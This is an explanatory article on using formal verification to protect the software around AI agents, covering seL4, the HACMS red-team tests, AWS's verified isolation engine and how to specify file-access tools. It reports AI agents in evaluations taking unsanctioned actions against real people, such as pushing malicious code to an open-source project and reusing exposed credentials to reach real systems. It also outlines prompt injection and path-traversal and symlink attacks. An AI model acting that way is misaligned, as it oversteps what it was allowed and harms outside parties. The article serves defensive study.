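# Formal verification as a defence against AI-driven attacks on the software that AI agents use

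## What a proof about software says, and what AI attackers change

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, for every input that the statement covers. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries this way, usually at great expense. The same method applies to the programs that AI agents depend on. An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions, and it acts through ordinary software. To open a file or send a message, it issues a tool call, which is a request for another program to do the job. That program relies on parsers (which decode incoming data), sandboxes (which limit what a running program can reach) and an operating system. Any of these may contain a flaw that an attacker can use. Since 2025, AI systems have become good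 at finding such flaws and turning them into working attacks, so it matters whether a proof still protects a program when the attacker is an AI system or a person using one.

### A small program and its proof

A function that computes the absolute value of a whole number x returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. Its user wants the result never to be negative. That requirement, written in logical notation, is the specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do.

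The function meets the specification if integers are unlimited, as in school arithmetic. A real processor, though, typically stores a whole number in 64 bits, which gives a range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. Since −2^63 has no positive counterpart in that range, negating it on an ordinary processor gives −2^63 again, and the function returns a negative "absolute value". This is the only input for which the function is wrong. Whether the function is correct therefore depends on the machine model, which is the proof's mathematical description of the language, processor and operating system.

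A proof under the 64-bit model goes by cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x lies between −(2^63 − 1) and −1, then −x lies between 1 and 2^63 − 1, which fits in 64 bits and is positive. The proof fails for the remaining value, −2^63. The programmer can repair the code, such as by making it report an error for this value, or weaken the specification to require a non-negative result only when x is not −2^63. With the weaker specification, whoever calls the function must make sure not to pass it −2^63. Adding such conditions is common and legitimate, but an attacker will look at exactly these conditions.

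Proofs about real programs can have many thousands of steps, too many for a person to check reliably. Proof writers use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. A small program at its core, the proof checker, accepts or rejects every step. Under the 64-bit model, the checker would reject the step "x is negative, so −x is positive" because it doesn't follow from the rules of 64-bit arithmetic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can rely on proofs written by an AI system without having to trust the system.

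A proof still relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be assumed correct for the proof to mean anything. It includes the specification, the machine model, the proof checker and the hardware. For a proof about source code, it also includes the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. A faulty compiler might drop the function's check for −2^63. The running program would then return negative numbers, even though the theorem about the source code would still be true.

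### What testing leaves open

A tester who wanted the same assurance about the absolute-value function would have to try all 2^64 inputs (about 1.8 × 10^19), which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. Testing random inputs at that rate for a year would give about a one in 585 chance of hitting the bad one. Testing every input to a function of two such numbers would take roughly 10^22 years. The proof needed three cases, and it would need the same three on a processor with 128-bit numbers.

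An experienced tester would try the ends of the range first and find this bug within a minute. In large programs, the inputs that trigger bugs are seldom so obvious, so testers usually use fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A fuzzer for a video decoder, for example, feeds it millions of generated files and checks for crashes. Fuzzing is best at exposing violations of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. A program lacks this property if it reserves 100 bytes for a file name and then copies in 300. Whoever supplied the name may be able to overwrite neighbouring data, including data that determines what the program runs next.

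FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to decode video, shows how testing can miss a bad value for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old memory-safety flaw that an AI model found there. The decoder divides each frame into slices and counts them with a 32-bit number. The table that records which slice owns which part of the picture has only 16 bits per entry, and in that table 65,535 means "no owner". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice gets the number 65,535, the decoder mistakes a non-existent neighbour for a real one, and it writes outside its memory. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but never with that number. A proof of memory safety would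 have had to establish that the slice number can never be 65,535 there. Nothing in the code guarantees this, so the attempt would have failed at that point. The flaw was probably minor, since Carlini's team thought it would be hard to turn into a real attack.

Failed attacks are a form of testing and have the same weakness. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on AI and software flaws that the absence of a successful attack is not a mathematical proof of security. It also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs. The theorem limits verification less than it might seem to, because a verifier only has to prove something about one particular program, and can rewrite that program until the proof succeeds.

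### Why the attacker's skill drops out

A formal verification theorem has roughly this form: for every input x that meets condition C, running program P on x under machine model M gives behaviour that specification S allows. The attacker chooses x. A skilled attacker chooses better than an unskilled one, and an AI system may choose faster and more cheaply than either, but they all choose from the same set of inputs, and the theorem covers every input in that set. This is the basis for the claim that a proof holds against an attacker of any skill, including one whose methods nobody has thought of yet.

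A proof can rule out attacks even if its specification does not mention them. Suppose someone has proved that a tool for reporting file sizes never changes any file. If an attacker could inject code, that is, make the tool run instructions of the attacker's choosing, the attacker could make it delete a file. The theorem excludes every run in which the tool changes a file, so no such injection is possible by any method. Any specification that forbids at least one thing the machine can do rules out total takeover in the same way. It may still allow partial control. For example, a proof that the tool changes no file does not rule out an attack that makes it reveal a password instead of a file size.

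All of this holds only if the attack falls within the specification and the machine model. An attack can fall outside them if the attacker supplies an input that C excludes, such as −2^63, and the calling program fails to block it. The attack may also cause harm that S permits, like the leaked password, or exploit something the real machine does that M leaves out. For example, a model that treats memory as perfectly separate boxes contains no buffer overflows, so a proof under that model cannot rule them out. Similarly, a proof under a model without a clock cannot rule out an attacker working out a secret key from how long a computation takes.

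A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how easily a formal model of software can be wrong. Carlini and colleagues explain that a remote attacker could crash the machine only if a number was both below one bound and above a higher one. That is impossible for ordinary integers, but OpenBSD compared 32-bit numbers by subtracting them. When two numbers are far enough apart, the subtraction wraps round and both comparisons come out true. A verifier who modelled these numbers as unlimited integers could have proved the crash impossible, with every step of the proof correct, even though an attacker could still cause it.

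So an attacker facing a verified program has reason to look for a false assumption in the proof instead of a bad input. Skill matters again in that search, and an AI system can look for false assumptions too.

### What has changed since 2025

If only a rare input triggers a flaw, the program is fairly safe from accidents but much less safe from someone who reads the code, works out that input and supplies it on purpose. The shortage of people who could do this was long a defence, especially at the stage of writing an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. According to CSET's explainer, which predates the models of 2026, AI could write exploits for simple web applications but was unreliable for more complex ones, such as those for memory-safety flaws in C and C++.

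That judgement no longer stands. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of what it could do to software. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier set the company's Opus 4.6 model to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to 29 more. They also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz fuzzing programme, with one run at each of some 7,000 entry points, and graded the crashes on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once, while Mythos Preview reached grade five, complete control over what the program executes next, on ten fully patched targets. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000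 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old one.

Mythos Preview found logic flaws as well as memory flaws. In a logic flaw, the program never touches forbidden memory but still does something it should not, such as letting a user log in without a password. Fuzzers rarely detect these flaws because nothing crashes. Ruling them out requires a proof of functional correctness, which shows that a program does exactly what its specification requires. That specification must cover much more than "never crash". Software written in a memory-safe language can also still contain memory flaws. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, even though it was written in such a language. The flaw was in one of the passages where these languages let programmers handle raw memory directly.

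Anthropic first responded by giving defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations to search their own and open-source code, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In October 2026 the company moved them into a wider programme that gives vetted security professionals access to newer models, including Mythos 5.1.

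Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview describes its own product, so it needs outside checks. In April Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that Anthropic had shown a selection of successes without the rate of false alarms, and that the security firm Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. The most careful outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the count of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above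 it in May, but spending on the search had jumped at the same time. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found a single low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages.

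The doubts about discovery are reasonable, but they give defenders little comfort, because if older and smaller models could already find many of these flaws, more attackers can find them. More reassuringly, Carlini's team report that even after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found, because the kernel's layered defences held. The team expect that defences which only make an attack tedious will weaken, since a model can get through tedious work with little effort, but that hard barriers will keep their value. A proof is a hard barrier within its specification and machine model.

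The alternative to proof is to fix flaws as they are found, and the time for that is shrinking. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, then attack machines that haven't installed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Phones and browsers may update quickly enough to cope. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, worry more about industrial equipment and household devices, which are rarely updated or can't be. Such software would gain most from being correct when it is released.

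Actual attacks lagged behind all this for months. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, officials had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, although Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (NCSC, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency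 seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Its examples of what AI now finds in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface. This suggests that proofs will not stop the current wave, since verifying a parser, for instance, does nothing about a forgotten key.

The most capable AI attackers are still improving, however. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that it was prompted by two AI models solving the hardest test network AISI has built, in which the testers had planted no flaws.

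### Three threats

Most of this evidence concerns direct attacks, in which an outsider uses an AI system to attack somebody else's software. The argument about attackers of any skill applies here without change. A hostile input fails if the proof covers it, whether a person or an AI system devised it.

An outsider can also attack by manipulating the agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Whether a proof helps depends on what the agent then does. If the planted text leads it to download a malformed video, a verified decoder is as safe as before, because the proof holds wherever the file came from. If the text leads it to delete the user's records through a well-formed tool call, a tool proven to delete exactly the named file will do so, and the user loses the records even though the software is correct.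 The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand have warned about agents with excessively broad access to systems, data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Such access determines how much a manipulated agent can do with correct software.

Finally, there is the attacking agent, which turns on software its operator gave it, or on other systems within its reach, with no outsider involved. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, treat this as a separate risk. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among their ten most important priorities. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, as the paper discloses.)

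AISI's *Incident Report* describes the clearest public case, from July 2026, in which seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge across 122 test runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agents believed the situation was real, or how likely such conduct is elsewhere.

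It was one of several such cases, though. Martin reports that over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In AISI's tests, the agents got out through the internet connection that the testers had left open, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. Even a sandbox with a complete proof of correctness would have let them through.

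## Choosing which software around an agent to verify

An agent on a rented server depends on tens of millions of lines of code, most of them in the operating system. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a US military research programme by people who managed it, reports that the strongest proof methods could then handle about 100,000 lines. Even if AI provers raise that limit a good deal, somebody has to decide which parts to verify first.

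### The path of one zip file

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a zip file that a stranger emailed. The agent framework, the program that runs the model in a loop and turns its output into tool calls, shows the model the message. The model issues a tool call to unpack the attachment. A tool server, which provides tools to agents, checks the call and starts an archive parser. The parser reads the directory at the end of the file, which lists the name, size and position of each document, then decompresses the documents and writes them to disk. A language runtime manages the parser's memory. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, carries out the disk writes and keeps programs out of one another's memory. On a rented server, a hypervisor also divides the physical machine into virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The processor runs all of this software.

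The stranger chose every byte of the archive. If a document has a name such as "../../.profile", a parser that doesn't check names will write outside the destination folder. If the archive's directory understates a document's size, the parser may write past the memory it has reserved. A ten-megabyte archive can unpack to about ten gigabytes and fill the disk. One of the invoices may also contain a prompt injection, which passes through every component below the model as ordinary text.

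A proof is more valuable when hostile input reaches the component directly, when an attacker would gain a lot by taking it over, and when many programs depend on it. The proof takes more work when the component is large or its code changes often, because a change can break the proof. The table applies these criteria to a typical agent on a Linux cloud server. Sizes are given only to the order of magnitude.

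| Component | Exposure to the archive | Privilege | Size in lines | Rate of change | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Extracted text, model output | User's credentials and files | Tens of thousands or more | Very high | Few to many |
| Tool server | File names, call arguments | User's files | Hundreds to thousands | High | Few to many |
| Archive parser | Every byte | Same as the tool server | Thousands to tens of thousands | Low | Very many |
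| Language runtime | Indirect, through the parser | Same as the parser | Hundreds of thousands | Moderate | Every program in the language |
| Kernel | File names, data to store | The whole virtual machine | Tens of millions | Very high | Every program on the machine |
| Hypervisor | Very little, unless the kernel falls | All virtual machines on the server | Thousands to millions | Moderate | All customers on the server |
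| Processor | Only as data and instructions | Everything | Hardware | Fixed once sold | Everything |

The archive parser and the hypervisor are the best candidates for verification. The parser reads every byte an attacker puts in the archive, and it is small and implements a format that has hardly changed in decades. Very little of the archive reaches the hypervisor, but whoever controls the hypervisor controls every virtual machine on the server, and the core that isolates those machines can be small. Linux is exposed and powerful enough to be worth verifying, but it is far too large.

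The agent framework is a harder case. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), cites a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks. But a framework may change every week, and a proof about last month's version is of little use. Reducing the framework's privileges makes more sense than verifying it. The same is true of the model. Dehghantanha counts the model's weights and system prompt as part of the trusted computing base, along with the sandboxes, the checks on tool calls and the store of passwords. Nobody can write a specification for the weights, though, let alone prove that they meet it. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted generator of code, so a useful guarantee has to hold even if the model does whatever the attacker wants.

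Fisher and colleagues reach a similar ranking by different reasoning. They argue that the software most worth verifying is what engineers can use to build systems that stay trustworthy under attack, such as hypervisors, sandboxes, compilers, file systems and cryptographic algorithms. They also advise against verifying existing code, because the verifier has to reconstruct what the programmers intended from the code and its documentation. For the zip file, this favours writing a new parser together with its proof over verifying the parser already installed.

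### Containing flaws or removing them

A verified isolating layer protects against undiscovered flaws in programs that nobody will ever verify. If an archive parser runs in its own compartment, where it can only read the archive and write to one folder, an attacker who takes over the parser gains access only to that folder. The same proof of the isolating layer covers parsers for PDFs, videos and future formats. The layer also restrains an agent that attacks the software around it.

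The attack still succeeds inside the compartment, where the attacker can alter the totals on the invoices or add instructions for the model to read. Designers can also put too much into one compartment. If the mailbox password is in the same compartment as the parser, an attacker who takes over the parser gets the password even though the isolation proof still holds.

Verifying the parser stops the attack at its first step without changing the system around it. A proof of functional correctness also rules out wrong output, so an unpacked invoice matches the one the sender packed. But an agent that reads email needs parsers for dozens of formats, and each parser needs its own specification and proof. The parser also shares memory with a runtime and usually with other libraries. Testers of lean-zip, a decompression library with machine-checked proofs, found its flaws outside the verified part.

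Software fault isolation lies between these choices. It confines a parser to one region of memory inside a larger program, without a separate virtual machine. Before the parser runs, a checker examines its machine code and accepts it only if it keeps to a subset of instructions that cannot read or write outside the region. This protects the rest of the program even if the parser is faulty, provided the checker is correct. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, point out that a bug in the checker would let supposedly confined code read protected memory, so they applied automated formal verification to a recent system of this kind, Lightweight Fault Isolation. Such checkers can be small. RockSalt, an older verified checker for browsers, has about 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof, by Fisher and colleagues' count, and ran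 faster than Google's checker. Software fault isolation is probably the best place to start for somebody who has to confine many parsers on a small budget.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known verified isolating layer is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the functions that must run with full privilege, such as memory management, message passing and access rights, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. The builders of seL4 finished the first proof in 2009, after about 11 person-years of proof work. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C at the time and has since grown to about 10,000.

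The central theorem is functional correctness: every behaviour of the C code is a behaviour that an abstract specification allows. The builders then proved security properties on top of it. These properties concern capabilities, which are unforgeable references to a resource combined with rights over it. A program without a capability for a piece of memory cannot name that memory, let alone change it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, sets out three results:

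- Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more rights than the access policy predicts.
- Integrity means that no component can modify data that the policy does not let it modify, whatever code it runs.
- Confidentiality means that no component can learn about another without permission, provided that the system meets stricter conditions on its configuration.

For an archive parser running in its own seL4 component, integrity is the important property. seL4's integrity proof assumes nothing about the parser's code, which may be the attacker's.

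seL4's builders also list what could still go wrong in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code and the processor's cache management are correct, and that the hardware works as modelled. Confidentiality holds only for the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. The builders worked out by hand which conditions make memory behave as the proof expects, and they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

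For an ordinary server, the assumption about devices may be the hardest to meet. Network cards and disk controllers can use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory, bypassing the protection that the kernel sets up for programs. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or don't misbehave. A faulty driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel, so the builders require verified drivers for these devices. Engineers would normally restrict the devices with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. But according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes into account the IOMMU or the debugging and profiling interfaces.

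How much of seL4 has been verified depends on the hardware. The proofs are most complete for the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit ARM board, where they cover functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the translation from C to machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. For 64-bit ARM, as of May 2026, the functional correctness proof was complete and the integrity proof was still in progress. For 64-bit x86, the architecture of most servers, only functional correctness has been proved, and the verified version cannot host a virtual machine. seL4's isolation theorems therefore do not apply to agent tools running on such a server. Proofs about timing channels and a concurrency framework that can handle seL4's size are also unfinished, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

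### The HACMS attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 in practice through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. The main aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional attackers had all the source code and documentation but no physical access, and attacks on the hardware were out of scope.

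The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles. They took over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. They also got from the main computer system of Boeing's helicopter into its flight-control computer. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune.

In the first 18-month phase, the defenders rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a memory-safe language and proved that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team then spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed. That version did not yet run seL4. In the next phase, seL4 divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified critical code and one for Linux with an ordinary camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly. This time the red team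 started with root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition. In six weeks they destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not leave the partition or disturb the flight.

This test is informative for agents because the attackers had root access. They started where a successful exploit would have left them, just as an attacker who has taken over the archive parser starts inside its compartment. They failed, but they were people with six weeks, and an AI attacker might do better. The integrity theorem is the reason to expect that it would not. The test adds evidence that the assumptions and the configuration held on a real vehicle, where engineers could easily have got them wrong. The seL4 project reports that hackers also failed to steal the drone in a later public contest, although an open contest gives less information than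 an attack by a professional team with root access.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved than the managers' account. It credits the defenders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but lists remaining problems, none of which involved a broken proof. The attackers got one aircraft past its geofence, the boundary that its software was supposed to enforce, because the specification did not match what people wanted from it. They made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how fast it could brake. Communications, much of which the programme had put out of scope, remained vulnerable. Some engineers had also misused the verification tools and believed they had guarantees that they did not have.

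Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter's redesign themselves, and the same steps would work for an agent. They first moved the whole mission system into a single virtual machine on seL4, which alone added no security. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small separate components. For the zip file, the equivalent is separating the unpacking tool from the agent framework and the passwords, and letting only finished documents pass between them.

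The boundaries in such a design depend on correct configuration. The seL4 team report that a system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights. They built a tool that generates the configuration and a proof that it matches the designer's diagram. The argument that a system matching the diagram would make the whole vehicle secure was still informal.

### Verified isolation in the cloud

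Most agents run in commercial data centres, where hypervisors isolate them. Mythos Preview's findings showed that writing a hypervisor in a memory-safe language is not enough to make it secure. In 2021, Columbia Engineering presented SeKVM, a modified version of Linux's hypervisor with a proof that it protects virtual machines in the cloud.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since put a verified component into commercial service. Its Nitro Hypervisor had enforced isolation between virtual machines since 2017, but it also contained device drivers and business logic and had not been designed for proof. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the company moved the isolating part into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, written in a restricted subset of the language Rust. The engine runs beneath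 the old hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The old hypervisor still decides which machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their contents directly. The engine now checks every operation on a customer's data before carrying it out. It is always on for servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

The proof of confidentiality uses a property called noninterference, which concerns any two states of the server that look the same to an observer and differ only in another customer's private data. After any step of the engine, the two resulting states must still look the same to that observer, apart from information that the specification deliberately releases. If a faulty engine set a public register to 1 whenever a private one was not zero, the observer could tell two such states apart after the step,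 and the proof would fail. The corresponding property for changes, integrity, requires that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other one unchanged.

The builders' accounts differ about how much of the engine the proofs cover. Mulligan's 2025 announcement to other researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes functional correctness for all operations and about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives 330,000 lines but a narrower scope. The proofs it describes cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations and part of the handling of memory faults. Proofs for the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and of the virtual interrupt controller are still to come, so devices remain a gap, as they do for seL4. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation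 Engine*, acknowledges that the proofs also assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

All of this comes from AWS itself. Saidi writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until that happens, outsiders can't confirm that the theorems match the descriptions, whereas anyone can download and recheck seL4's proofs. The engineering choice still looks sound, because AWS built a smaller component that made most of its existing hypervisor irrelevant to isolation, rather than trying to verify that hypervisor.

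### The case for proving agents' infrastructure

*AI Security Priorities* would extend this approach to much of what agents run on. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI coding agents may lower the cost of proofs enough to verify many components that were previously out of reach. They suggest proving how data can flow between the computers in a data centre, and building verified logs that an agent cannot alter or leave incomplete. They also want operators to be able to state a rule such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C" and have a proof that the network settings enforce it.

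They also propose a verified limit on how much data an agent can upload. How much this limit helps depends on the size of the secret. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, an agent would need 500 days to steal a 500-gigabyte model, but it could send out a password in the first second. The malicious code that an agent offered to an open-source project in AISI's tests would also have fitted easily under any practical cap.

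Gekker and colleagues advise projects to pick "specific, high-value security properties" where a proof would remove a serious risk and AI has newly made that proof feasible. They also warn that companies will not accept controls that stop agents from doing useful work. They think companies that run agents internally have an advantage, because they control the whole system and can inspect traffic that a public cloud provider would have to leave private. The weak point is the premise that proofs will become cheaper, which the agenda offers as a possibility. But the advice to choose a few properties would be right even if proofs stayed expensive.

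### How one unverified component undoes the guarantee

A proof about a component assumes that nothing else changes the component's memory while it runs. Any unverified code with the same privilege can violate that assumption. If a verified zip parser shares a process with an unverified image decoder, a malicious picture inside the archive can take over the decoder and, through it, the parser's memory. The proof still holds for the code that was verified, but the process is now running the attacker's code. A driver inside the Linux kernel can likewise overwrite the memory of every program on the machine, and a network card with direct memory access (DMA) can overwrite seL4's.

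AWS therefore had to verify the new engine and also reduce the old hypervisor's privileges. If the hypervisor had kept its direct access to customers' memory, an attacker could have used it to bypass the verified code. Agents often have a similar weakness. If the framework also gives the model a general command-line tool outside the compartment, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the model run that tool without going through the verified parser.

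To check for such gaps, a designer can write down one property and list everything that could violate it. For the zip file, the property might be that a hostile archive changes nothing outside one folder. If everything runs in one virtual machine, the list includes the parser, its runtime, the tool server, the agent framework and all of Linux, including its drivers. If the parser runs in its own virtual machine with no network connection or passwords, the parser, its runtime and its copy of Linux no longer belong on the list, because the isolating layer contains whatever they do. The isolating layer, the hardware, its devices and the small program that copies finished documents into the folder all stay on the list. That program reads input from a machine the attacker may control and can write to the user's files. It may be only a few hundred lines long, so it is the obvious thing to verify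 next.

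## Writing the specification and checking that it says enough

The small program that copies documents out of the parser's compartment is short enough to verify, but somebody first has to write down what it must do. That specification can be wrong even if the proof is correct, as happened with the geofence in the HACMS tests. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells such services, but the studies of AI-written specifications mostly support their argument.

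### What each kind of property rules out

Specifying that a program never crashes takes almost no work, because the requirement is the same for every program. Stronger properties usually need longer specifications and rule out more attacks, as the table shows for the archive parser.

| Property | What it requires of the parser | An attack it rules out | An attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
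| No crash | It finishes normally on every archive | A malformed archive stops the service | The parser reads past its buffer without crashing and copies the neighbouring bytes into a document |
| Memory safety | It never reads or writes memory it should not | An overlong file name overwrites data that controls the program | A document named "../../.profile" lands outside the folder |
| Functional correctness | It produces exactly the documents that the specification prescribes, in the right place | The misplaced document, or an invoice with altered totals | A leak through anything the specification leaves free |
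| Confidentiality | Its visible behaviour is the same whatever the secret data are | A password leaks through any output in the machine model | A leak through timing, if the model has no clock |
| Integrity | It changes only the data that a policy lets it change | A hijacked parser overwrites the user's other files | A harmful change that the policy permits |

A memory-safe program can still crash. A program in a memory-safe language stops if it tries to read the hundredth entry of a ten-entry list, which protects the memory but lets an attacker halt the service. For C code, verifiers can handle both properties together by compiling the program with sanitizers, extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. A proof that the compiled program never crashes then also rules out the invalid accesses that the sanitizers detect.

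Functional correctness also does not guarantee confidentiality. A specification might define the text of a document but allow any value in the unused bytes at the end of a record. A parser could then fill those bytes with whatever was in memory, perhaps a password, and still meet the specification. A confidentiality proof like the one for AWS's isolation engine would rule out this leak.

The right specification depends on what an attacker could gain. Memory safety may be enough for a video decoder in a compartment that holds no secrets, but it removes little of the danger from a tool that hands files to an agent, because that tool can do the most harm by opening the wrong file without any memory error.

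### Three specifications for one folder

Suppose an agent has a tool for reading files, and its owner, Ana, wants the tool to read only what is in /home/ana/shared. At least three specifications seem to express that requirement.

The weakest specification is a prefix rule, which requires every path the tool opens to begin with "/home/ana/shared". A program can meet this rule by comparing the two strings, and the proof is short. But ".." in a path means the parent folder, so "/home/ana/shared/../.ssh/id_ed25519" satisfies the rule but leads to Ana's private login key. An attacker can put that path into an email as a prompt injection, and the agent may pass it to the tool. The rule also admits "/home/ana/shared-old/tax.pdf", which is in a different folder whose name also begins with "shared".

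A normalised-path rule stops both attacks. It removes each ".." together with the folder name before it, then compares whole folder names instead of characters. The path to the key becomes "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", which is outside the shared folder. However, the rule checks only the text of the path, and a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that redirects to another path, can make an allowed path lead elsewhere. If "/home/ana/shared/notes.txt" is a link to the key, the tool will read the key even though the path obeys the rule. Zip archives can contain symbolic links, so a stranger may be able to plant one if the agent unpacks archives into the shared folder.

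A programmer might respond by making the tool follow all links, check where the path leads, and then open the file. That leaves a short gap between the check and the opening. An attacker who controls another program with write access to the folder can leave an ordinary file at notes.txt during the check, then replace it with a link before the tool opens it. The swap may take thousands of attempts, but a program can make them automatically.

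The opened-file rule also covers this case, because it requires the file to be in the tree of folders under /home/ana/shared when the operating system opens it for the tool. To prove that the tool follows the rule, a verifier needs a machine model that includes links and lets other programs change the file system between any two steps of the tool. If the model assumed that the tool runs alone, the check-then-open program would pass too, and the proof would not rule out the swap. On Linux, a programmer can meet the rule with openat2, a system call that can refuse any path leading outside a given starting folder while it opens the file. The kernel then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

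Even with the opened-file rule, Ana still has to decide whether the agent may read a file that is both inside the folder and outside it. This can happen because many file systems let one file have two names, through a hard link. The specification also needs to say when the tool must return a file, because a tool that refuses every request would meet all three rules. If the requested file is in the folder and the tool has permission to read it, the tool must return exactly its contents.

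### True theorems that protect nobody

The tool that refuses everything illustrates a weak result. A standard example is a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be sorted. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

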